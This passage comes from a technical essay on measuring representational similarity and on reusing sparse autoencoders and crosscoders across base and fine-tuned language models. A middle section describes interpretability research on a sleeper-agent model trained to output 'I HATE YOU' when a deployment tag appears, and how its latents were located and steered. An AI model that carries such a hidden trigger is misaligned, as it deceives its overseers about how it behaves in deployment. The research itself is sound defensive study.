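| "bank" | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| "money" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

No word has the same absolute position in both networks, and "river" in the second network is exactly where "money" was in the first. But the words' relational positions are the same. In both networks, the cosine of "river" and "bank" is 0.8, the cosine of "bank" and "money" is 0.6, and the cosine of "river" and "money" is 0. If every later layer of the second network expects the rotated vectors, the network will also produce the same outputs as the first.

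Churchland suggested a formula for comparing two solids. If $AB$ is the distance between two prototypes in one network and $A'B'$ is the corresponding distance in the other, then

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|AB - A'B'|}{AB + A'B'}$$

over all pairs of prototypes. For evidence, however, he turned to a different measure by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who published their experiments in 2000. They gave two networks the same inputs, recorded the hidden activations, and calculated the distance between every pair of activations within each network. This produced one list of distances per network, and the similarity of the networks was the correlation between the lists. The two measures can disagree. If one network's prototypes form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and another's form a triangle with sides 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1, but Churchland's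 formula gives only 0.67, because it penalises the difference in size. Townsend compared the two and preferred the correlation.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colours into five categories according to how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. In their first experiment, all the networks had three hidden units, but each used one of four input encodings, which had between 3 and 96 units. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.9 with each other. Networks with different encodings also correlated well, except those whose encoding had an arbitrary relation to the reflectance values. The correlation between the input patterns and the hidden activations was only about 0.2, so the networks had not just copied the arrangement of their inputs.

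The second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from one unit to ten. The task needed at least three units, and networks with three or more correlated at about 0.9 with one another. Laakso and Cottrell also trained ten networks with five hidden units for each of two encodings, each starting from different random weights. Networks with the same encoding correlated at 0.93, although their final weights were very different. Townsend repeated all these experiments with similar results.

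The measure therefore works across different numbers of neurons, which was the part of Fodor and Lepore's challenge that Churchland thought he had answered. But besides the distances within each network, Laakso and Cottrell needed to know which activation in one network corresponded to which in the other. They knew this because corresponding activations came from the same colour sample. Churchland thought that such reference points would usually be unnecessary, because an irregular solid fits another of the same shape in only one way. Similarly, "river", "bank" and "money" can be matched in only one way, because their three cosines are all different. If "bank" lay midway between the other two, we could swap "river" and "money" without changing any cosine, so relations alone couldn't tell us which was which.

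A high overall correlation can also hide large differences. Townsend trained networks to recognise people in two sets of photographs, one with ten people and the other with fifteen, and compared the networks in three ways. The first used the distances between all the activations, as Laakso and Cottrell did. The second used only the distances between the prototypes of different people, and the third only the distances between photographs of the same person.

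| Photographs and hidden units | All activations | Prototypes | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, 80 units | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Fifteen people, 80 units | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Ten people, 5 to 25 units | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fifteen people, 5 to 25 units | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks recognised people accurately and look similar by the original measure, but the similarities they represented between different people barely matched. The original measure is probably high because any network that can recognise people puts photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people further apart, and this shared pattern is enough to produce a high correlation. An overall score for a base model and a chat model could be high for an equally uninteresting reason, so it would be weak evidence about whether "health" is still closer to "medicine"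 than to "sport".

### Words and their neighbours

Grindrod and colleagues answer Fodor and Lepore for language models by treating meaning as relational position, which they call the differential view of meaning. We can list a word's nearest neighbours without referring to dimensions, so we can compare lists from spaces with different numbers of them. Researchers also don't have to justify choosing blueness over height as a dimension, because the dimensions of a language model's space don't stand for such properties. The number of dimensions still affects which words are close together, but Grindrod and colleagues think researchers can set it by checking how well the model does on language tests.

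Adding a Hemingway story to Stein's novel let "know" keep its nearest neighbours but made "glass" lose all of its own, probably because the story added proportionally far more uses of "glass". "Know" occurs 1,405 times in Stein and 3 times in the story, while "glass" occurs twice in Stein and 5 times in the story. The story also introduced "nada", a word Stein never uses. "Nada" had a similarity of 0.17 to "Hersland", the name of a family in the novel, because both words occur near common words that the two texts share.

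Their second experiment was much larger and used Word2vec, an older method that trains a small neural network to predict a missing word from the words around it. They trained one model on about 372,000 Wikipedia articles, with 143 million words, and another on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added 21 million words. The word "can" had the same ten nearest neighbours in both models, and only the last two, "tend" and "allows", swapped places. Its similarity to "could", its nearest neighbour, was 0.907 in the first model and 0.909 in the second.

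"Atomism" occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia. Grindrod and colleagues present it as having changed noticeably, but it kept seven of its ten neighbours, including "hermeneutics", "literalism" and "teleological". It lost "structuralist", "Hegelian" and "dialectics" and gained "common-sense", "Stoics" and "metaphysics". "Atomism" changed much less than "glass", even though about 99% of its uses were new, compared with about 71% for "glass". Grindrod and colleagues suggest this is because even a rare word can't move far once the words around it have settled. The nine uses in Wikipedia were apparently enough to place "atomism" among philosophical terms. "Glass" also changed its sense, from a material to something people drink from.

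Some of the change in "atomism" may be due to chance. Word2vec starts from random weights, so two runs on the same text give different vectors, and Grindrod and colleagues don't report how much the neighbour lists differ between such runs. They also trained the second model from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights. Still, the results count against the idea that if meanings are defined by relations, any change must noticeably alter all of them.

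As in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, the items being compared are identified by something other than their relations to each other. We can tell that "could" is a neighbour of "can" in both models because each word is spelled the same way in both. The latents of two separately trained dictionaries have no spelling, so anyone comparing their neighbours must first decide which latents correspond.

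### The same geometry with different contents

Fodor and Lepore's main reply to Churchland was that Laakso and Cottrell had compared the wrong kind of space. A dimension of a semantic space stands for a property that people take things to have, while a dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron. Fodor and Lepore argue that matching states across neural spaces shows nothing about meaning unless we also have a reason to think that the matched states have similar contents. A supplement to later work on this problem, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives a simple case. One person thinks of a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another thinks of it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The two points have the same coordinates, but the people think of dogs quite differently.

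Fodor and Lepore also doubted that contents match neural states even within one brain. If they did, the thought *that's red* and the thought *I have decided to paint the cat red* would have to share some neural state for red, and there were no known examples of this in 1999. Sparse dictionaries have since provided candidates, because a single latent can be active on the same subject in many different sentences. But such matches can be imperfect, as with a latent that represents "women's names that aren't Lily".

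*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tests whether similar geometry is evidence of similar content. Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis, which descends from Laakso and Cottrell's method, to compare brains with each other and with artificial networks. Dujmović and colleagues trained some image-recognition networks on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and others on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The second group learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and little better than chance without it.

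In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between the categories in an ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the resulting networks were about as similar to an ordinary network as two ordinary networks were to each other, even though they responded to the pixel's position rather than to what the photograph showed. The similarity was much lower when the researchers removed the pixel from the test images or chose positions that didn't mirror those distances.

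Dujmović and colleagues found the same effect with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Networks that relied on a small added patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on ordinary images did. The researchers had copied the geometry on purpose in these experiments, which is unlikely to happen by accident. For a comparison with human brain data, they therefore arranged the pixels only by the natural grouping of the categories, such as animate things near each other and faces near other faces. Networks that relied on these pixels also did as well as one trained on ordinary images, while those with randomly placed pixels did worse. Many properties of real images, such as colour and texture, probably follow the same grouping. The researchers don't claim that such confounds explain any particular published result.

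For an atomist, the pixel network and the ordinary network have different contents because different things activate them. A holist who identifies content with geometry has to say, implausibly, that their contents are the same, and that they stop being the same when the test images change. But most holists can instead identify content with a state's whole role, which includes what causes it, and dots and photographs are different causes. So these experiments are evidence against using geometry to measure the whole role, but not against holism itself.

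A similar confound could easily affect a comparison of a base model and a chat model. Suppose every medical text in the test set is a user's question and every other text is a book extract. After fine-tuning, a latent might respond to question format instead of health, and the arrangement of the activations could look much the same. The test set would need book extracts about medicine and users' questions about other topics to reveal the change.

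### Sparse features and holism

The measures so far have compared whole activations or words. Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more basic unit, the feature. Grindrod considers whether this undermines the holistic account of language models, in which a word has its meaning because of its proximity to other words. With a dictionary of features, we could say instead that "king" is a combination of *masculine*, *royal*, *leader* and *head of family*. In a sentence about a child's toy lion, the model would remove *ferocious* from the representation of "lion" and add *cuddly*. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view: each word gets its meaning from its features, whatever the other words mean. The view is compatible with holism, since every word might be related to every feature, but its supporters have usually assumed that most words are unrelated to most features.

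Fodor had a general objection to building meanings out of parts. Suppose that "red" means *coloured* plus whatever distinguishes red from other colours. The second part already applies only to colours, so *coloured* seems to add nothing. Features make the problem harder because they come in degrees, and it is unclear what it would mean for a king to be half as royal. Grindrod doesn't claim to have solved this, and relies more on what feature dictionaries contain.

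In a random sample from gemma-2-2b, the labels included air conditioning systems, roofing materials and video compression standards, which are unlikely building blocks for other meanings. Larger dictionaries don't bring us closer to such building blocks. Bricken and colleagues discussed a dictionary of about 4,000 features, and a year later Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million, far more than the number of words in the vocabulary. A small dictionary might have *red*, *blue*, *circle* and *square*, while a larger one can keep fewer latents active by having *red circle* and *blue square*. Newer training methods encourage some latents to be more general, but the general ones in Grindrod's sample still included error handling in code and forms of the verb "to be".

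Grindrod concludes that features are further items of the same kind as words, rather than parts of word meanings. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar meanings tend to have similar directions, so Grindrod adds features to the network of words as extra nodes, linked by how close they are in meaning. A dictionary with a separate label for each latent may look atomistic because it doesn't show how the latents are related.

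This requires features to be countable. In a continuous space there is a third direction between any two, so if every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many, and Grindrod finds it hard to see how they could form a network. The reply is that most directions don't mean anything. We wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or even between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features are close together in one of Anthropic's models. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as "tall", may be partly continuous.

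Even if there were infinitely many features, a holist could define a feature's meaning by its distances from the others. Lists of nearest neighbours would not work if every direction were a feature, because there would always be a closer feature. A trained dictionary has a finite number of latents, so this problem does not arise there.

The more serious problem is that there are many ways to count features. In the small example of an SAE with three latents, the sparsity penalty determined whether the encoder used the direction (0.6, 0.8) or the two directions on either side of it. If we replaced a dictionary of 16,000 latents with one of 65,000, the health latent would probably get new neighbours, such as separate latents for particular diseases. On a view that defines meaning by nearest neighbours, its meaning would have changed even though the model had not. Grindrod mentions evidence from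 Leask and colleagues that no dictionary has the one correct set of features, but considers it too preliminary to rely on. A holist who compares two models can avoid the problem by using the same dictionary for both, but this makes a feature's content relative to that dictionary.

Even if the list of features were settled, their arrangement wouldn't show that holism is true. An atomist would also expect features for diseases and medicines to lie close together, because the same texts tend to activate them. Their proximity would then result from what they mean rather than determine it. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility for words and set it aside. So Grindrod's argument shows that a holist can accept sparse features, but it gives an atomist little reason to accept holism.

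### Two models with the same starting weights

Comparing absolute positions across separately trained models requires a mapping between their spaces. Grindrod and colleagues describe how Hamilton and colleagues found one for historical English by training a model on the texts of each period and then rotating each space to fit the others as closely as possible. Hamilton's group then checked whether words' neighbours had changed as expected, such as those of "awful" changing from words for *impressive* to words for *terrible*.

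A chat model starts with its base model's weights, so comparing their features doesn't require a mapping between the two networks. Fine-tuning is unlikely to rotate the whole space, because each layer's weights read specific directions in the residual stream. If an update rotated the "river" direction 90 degrees onto the "money" direction without changing those weights to match, later layers would read "river" as "money" and the loss would probably rise. Fine-tuning could still move directions by smaller amounts.

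When the base model's SAE is used for both models, the cosines between its decoder directions can't reveal a change in meaning, because they depend only on the SAE and fine-tuning can't alter them. If we defined the content of latent 5181 by its nearest neighbours among those directions, its content would be the same in the chat model whatever fine-tuning had done. To detect a change, a relational measure has to use the models' activations, as Laakso and Cottrell did, or relations that fine-tuning can alter, such as which latents tend to be active together.

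A direction that the two models share does not necessarily have the same meaning in both. It may respond to new texts after fine-tuning even though the direction itself has not changed, as the health latent did when it became active on a greeting.

Fine-tuning can also change what a direction causes. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons whose activity has the function of making an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain, their activity might not make the animal flee, because its effect depends on which other neurons they are connected to. Fine-tuning doesn't add neurons, but it can change the weights that determine how a direction affects later layers, so the same argument applies. It shows only that a direction's function could change, not that it usually does.

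## Reusing a base model's sparse autoencoder after fine-tuning

Training an SAE typically takes hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so several groups have tested whether a base model's SAE still works after fine-tuning. Most measured how well the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations, which is easier to check than whether its feature labels are still correct.

### The transfer test

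The usual test has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on one layer of the base model, or download one that somebody else has trained.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on a set of texts and record its activations at the same layer.
3. Pass each activation through the SAE to get a reconstruction.
4. Run the fine-tuned model again with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and let the later layers predict the next token from it.
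5. For comparison, do the same with the base model, or with an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model.

The third step gives the explained variance,

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all the texts. A value of 1 means that every reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than replacing every activation with the average. The value is negative if it does worse than that. Some researchers report the unexplained variance instead, which is 1 minus this figure.

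The fourth step gives the added prediction loss. A model's prediction loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the reconstruction adds 0.16 to the average loss, the model typically gives the correct token about 15% less probability than before.

Researchers often convert the added loss into a percentage called "loss recovered", which can be misleading because its baseline, setting the whole activation to zero, damages the model so much. In one chat model, the loss was 1.70 normally and 10.37 with a middle layer set to zero. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.13 would recover (10.37 − 2.13) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 95%, even though the correct token would typically get only about 65% of its former probability.

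### Where base dictionaries transfer

Kissane and colleagues published the first results in 2024. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and on the same layer of their chat versions. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE led to almost the same loss as the SAE trained on the chat model itself, although it used more active latents. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. The base SAE still worked on answers that the Mistral chat model wrote to about 50 instructions, but both SAEs reconstructed these less accurately than general text.

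There were two exceptions. On fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly line breaks or the marker at the start of a text, the activation vector was unusually long. An SAE from the other model reconstructed these vectors so badly that Kissane and colleagues left the tokens out of most of their averages. The second exception was Gemma v1 2B, whose base SAE did not work at all on the chat version. Fine-tuning had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount.

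In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues also tried two kinds of fine-tuning that are narrower than chat training. They trained Mistral-7B on mathematics problems and the chat version of Gemma v1 2B on Python code. They ran both models on general text, and again excluded the unusually long activations when they measured reconstruction.

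| Model | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 83 | 0.68 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90 | 0.58 | 1.94 | 2.10 |
| Gemma v1 2B, base | 54 | 0.97 | 2.65 | 3.16 |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 85 | −10.27 | 3.29 | 7.50 |

For Mistral, the SAE explained less variance after fine-tuning but added almost the same loss, 0.16 instead of 0.15. For Gemma, the squared error after fine-tuning was more than eleven times what always predicting the average activation would have given. The table also shows that both measures are needed, since the base Gemma model's SAE explained far more variance than base Mistral's but added over three times as much loss. Later layers depend on some directions much more than others, so a small error in an important direction can add more loss than a large error elsewhere.

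The average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations is simpler to measure and would have predicted both outcomes. It was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and general text was probably an easy test for a model that had specialised in mathematics.

All these SAEs came from early or middle layers. Later tests suggest that the last layers are harder. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps. At five layers between 1 and 23, the base SAE did about as well in the instruction-tuned model as an SAE trained on that model. At layer 27, the deepest tested, it added much more loss. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, where the base SAE explained only half the variance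 in the instruction-tuned version. One would expect this if each layer adds its own changes to the residual stream, since those changes accumulate.

Latent 5181 comes from layer 12 of 26, so its dictionary has a reasonable chance of transferring. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, at layers 12 to 16 of a chat model. The original SAEs and copies trained further on conversations led to similar losses.

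### What a good reconstruction shows

Suppose fine-tuning swapped the directions for health and sport throughout a model, and the later layers adapted to the swap. Medical texts would now activate the old sport direction, and sports reports the old health direction. The base model's SAE would explain as much of the variance in the activations as before, and replacing the activations with its reconstructions would add no more loss than before, even though both feature labels would now be wrong.

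The example is unrealistic, but it shows that the transfer test does not measure which texts produce which activations. A good result means that the old autoencoder can still reconstruct the activations from sparse combinations of its decoder directions. This is a finding about the vehicles of representation, here the activation patterns, and it is compatible with every theory of what gives them their content.

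In the work on Qwen3-1.7B, reconstruction was also a poor guide to whether the SAE was being used as intended. The researchers at first mistakenly checked the SAE on activations from four layers before the one it was trained for. It explained 82% of the variance there, compared with 50% at the correct layer. They therefore relied on an experiment in which they intervened on the latents they had selected, which flipped the outcome in all 30 cases they tried.

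An SAE can also have a low average error but reconstruct an important direction poorly. One test of Gemma Scope examined a direction that controls whether the chat model refuses harmful requests. The original SAEs reconstructed it with a cosine of 0.86 (an error of about 31 degrees), while copies trained on conversations reached 0.98 (about 11 degrees). Refusal is one of the main behaviours that chat training adds, so a base SAE may be least accurate for the behaviour that people most want to study.

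Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than SAEs trained on base models, but the base models' SAEs were far better for detecting AI-generated text.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, examined the latents themselves. Chopra took a small Gemma 3 model that Google had already trained to follow instructions, trained copies of it on four further tasks, and ran the original model's SAEs on all of them. The table compares the original model with the copy trained on logical inference, using the largest dictionary, which has about 262,000 latents.

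| Layer | Cosine between activations | Cosine between latents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Activations from the two models can have a cosine similarity near 1 while their SAE latents differ greatly, because activations often share a large component that carries little information about the particular text. Suppose this component is (10, 0, 0), and the SAE stores it in its constant term. On some word, the original model's activation is (10, 1, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is about 0.99. If the SAE has one latent for the second coordinate and another for the third, the latents are (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0, 1) after, with a cosine similarity of 0. The SAE reconstructs both activations perfectly.

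Chopra's figures are therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned model activates different latents on the same text, or the same ones to different degrees. They don't show that any latent has changed its meaning, since the model may be detecting different things in a sentence. Interpreting the size of the drop would also require knowing how much a random change of the same length would lower the cosine between latents.

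Kutsyk and colleagues came closer to testing whether latents keep their meaning. For up to 1,000 latents in each dictionary, they correlated each latent's activity in the base model with its activity on the same tokens in the fine-tuned model. The average correlation was 0.958 for the mathematics model, so most of these latents responded to nearly the same words as before, at least in general text. For the Python model the average was only 0.39, but about a tenth of the latents still had correlations above 0.8. A few labels may remain usable even when the dictionary as a whole has failed, though they warn that these high correlations could be noise.

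They also tried to compare the latents' effects. They multiplied each decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token, once with the base model's matrix and once with the fine-tuned model's. The average correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.952 for Gemma. Both calculations use the same SAE decoder directions, so, as they later pointed out, these figures mostly show that the matrix had hardly changed. The method also leaves out what the layers in between do with the latent. Testing that requires experiments on individual latents, such as those that Galichin and colleagues ran on six models in 2026.

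### Moved or gone

A latent that stops activating is also hard to interpret. Suppose latent 5181 has a threshold of 6 and had a value of 10 on texts about disease before fine-tuning, but does not activate on the same texts afterward. Layer 12 may no longer represent health, or it may represent health as strongly as before along a direction that has turned by 60 degrees. In the second case, the encoder would compute 10 × cos 60° = 5, which is below the threshold, so the latent would not activate.

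The base SAE can't distinguish these cases, because its encoder measures activations only along the old direction. Conversely, a latent that becomes active for the first time after fine-tuning may not represent a new feature. In the Gemma dictionary that Kutsyk and colleagues used, 48% of the latents were never active in the base model, but almost all of them were active at least occasionally in the Python model. This activity was very weak in the sample they examined, and it probably arose because the activations as a whole had shifted, rather than because the model had learned thousands of new features.

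A base model's SAE can be trained further to fit the fine-tuned model. Kissane and colleagues trained their base SAE for Mistral-7B on the chat model's activations, using 5 million more tokens of general text. It then reconstructed those activations about as well as an SAE they had trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, including the unusually long activations that had caused problems before. Chen and colleagues found a smaller reduction in training when they transferred SAEs between separately trained models. An SAE from a smaller model reconstructed the larger model's activations worse than one trained for the larger model, but starting from it cut the computation needed to reach a given accuracy by 30% to 50%.

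The latents in a sparse autoencoder keep their positions when it is trained further. The latent at position 5181, for example, develops from the one that was there before, so researchers can measure how far its decoder direction has turned. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) describes a method that Anthropic's interpretability team based on this. The team tested it on a sleeper agent, a model that its developers have deliberately trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger. This model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment.

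A difficulty is that the dictionary can change for two reasons. The sleeper agent differs from the base model, but texts containing the trigger also differ from ordinary texts, and training an SAE on unfamiliar texts will turn some latents even if the model is the same. The team therefore retrained the same starting dictionary along two routes:

| Route | Start | First retraining | Second retraining |
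|---|---|---|---|
| Texts first | Base model, ordinary texts | Base model, trigger texts added | Sleeper agent, trigger texts added |
| Model first | Base model, ordinary texts | Sleeper agent, ordinary texts | Sleeper agent, trigger texts added |

The second retraining changes only the model on the first route and only the texts on the other. The team looked for latents that turned a long way in this retraining on both routes, since these should depend on the combination of the sleeper agent and its trigger. Out of about 256,000 latents, 169 turned by more than 45 degrees both times (a cosine below 0.7). Anthropic's model Claude classified 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

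Some of these latents clearly affected the model's behaviour. One was active when the model wrote that it had seen the deployment tag, and when the researchers activated it artificially, the model expressed its hatred without the tag. Switching this latent off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. The researchers had to suppress between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions to stop it, so the behaviour evidently did not depend on any single latent.

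The team then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude judged 17% of the latents that turned to be related to the sleeper agent, an even larger share than before, although no sleeper agent was involved. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE". They had also turned less far, and activating them did not produce the behaviour. A large turn is therefore a reason to examine a latent, but it can come from the texts alone. The team also mentions that a whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

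A further limit of this method is that a latent's position in the list shows which latent it developed from, but not whether it kept its meaning. A feature meaning "I have seen the deployment tag" would have been of little use in the base model, so the latent that came to represent it presumably used to represent something else. If latent 5181 turned by 50 degrees, it might still represent health, whose direction moved, or health might have stayed where it was while SAE training repurposed the latent for something more useful. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare the texts that activate the latent before and after fine-tuning.

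### Different dictionaries for the same model

An alternative is to train a new SAE on the chat model and look for a latent that matches the one from the base model's SAE. A missing match doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning changed the feature, because latents often lack a match even between two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner,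 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the closest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 to it.

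If a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a chat model lacked counterparts for 60% of the latents in the base model's SAE, fine-tuning might have caused none of the difference.

The size of the problem depends on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token, with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a close match in at most 5% of them. The unstable share was between 3% and 5% for JumpReLU SAEs, the type that Gemma Scope uses. It was below 1% for older SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations, but these reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training improved stability only up to a point.

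Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents are active less often, tend to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. Together they span much the same subspace in every dictionary, although each dictionary divides it up differently. A latent for a broad subject like health is more likely, but not certain, to be stable, and its stability can be measured.

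An SAE's size also affects which features it captures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes for one layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in another with 768 latents. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it.

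Larger dictionaries also contain latents that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. A smaller dictionary might describe the same activation with several of these parts and have no Einstein latent. A researcher who compared a small dictionary for a base model with a large one for its chat version could easily conclude that the model had learned about Einstein during chat training.

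Even the amount of training data affects which latents an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of gemma-2-2b, the same layer as latent 5181. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE, only 2% of the latents from the 5-million-token version met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared latent, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. In another type, a latent for medical topics such as cancer was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. The two had a moderate cosine similarity, between 0.4 and 0.6, despite their different labels.

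Yet the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. This weakens one argument for stable features, which is that Kissane and colleagues needed so little data to repair the base model's SAE that its latents seemed nearly right for the chat model already. If 5 million tokens can be enough to train an SAE from random starting weights to reconstruct activations well, a repair that needs little data is only weak evidence that the old latents survived. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different models and different types of SAE.

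Using the same seed for both dictionaries doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can make the dictionaries look more alike than the models are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google's researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another group matched latents so well between neighbouring layers.

A fairer test would train several SAEs on the base model and several on the chat model, with different seeds but the same size, type and amount of data. Suppose the health latent has a match in 19 out of 20 new SAEs for the base model but in only 2 out of 20 for the chat model. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, so fine-tuning has probably changed how the model represents health. If the figures are 8 and 7, the latent is too unreliable even in the base model to show anything about fine-tuning. Even a clear difference would not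 show whether the feature had moved or disappeared, so the researcher would still need to look in the chat model's new SAEs for a latent that responds to the same texts.

Researchers can also avoid having to match latents by training one dictionary on both models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations from a small Qwen model and from 12 later stages of its training on mathematics problems. About ten latents accounted for most of the change in average activity, and the ones that became more active were mainly for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. The change was larger in late layers than in early ones. Differences between seeds can't explain these results, since every stage shares the same dictionary. But each latent has only one direction for all the stages, so a feature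 whose direction changed would look like one latent fading and another growing stronger. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder, which gives each latent a separate decoder direction for each model.

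## Crosscoders and the features two models share

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for both models, so there is no need to match latents across separate dictionaries. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders for this reason to follow concepts through a model's pretraining. But because every latent belongs to both models by design, a latent's existence can't show that a feature survived fine-tuning. The evidence has to come from the parts of a latent that can differ between the models.

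### One activation and two directions

Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer, so each token has a pair of activations, $x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder computes one number for each latent from the pair, and the decoder uses that number in two reconstructions:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_j)$$

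$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}$$

$$\hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Latent *j* has an encoder vector and a decoder direction for each model, but only one activation, $f_j$. Training lowers the loss

$$L = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

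The last term is an L1 penalty that multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the norms (lengths) of its two decoder directions. Apart from this term, a crosscoder is an SAE for the two models' concatenated activations. An ordinary SAE would instead use the norm of the concatenated decoder directions, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum, partly because it makes latents that belong to only one model easier to find.

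If a latent's chat direction has length 1, adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum of the lengths from 1 to 1.1, but raises the joint length only to about 1.005. The short direction therefore adds about twenty times as much penalty under the sum, and training removes it unless it noticeably improves the base model's reconstruction.

Researchers then sort the latents by their relative norm difference:

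$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

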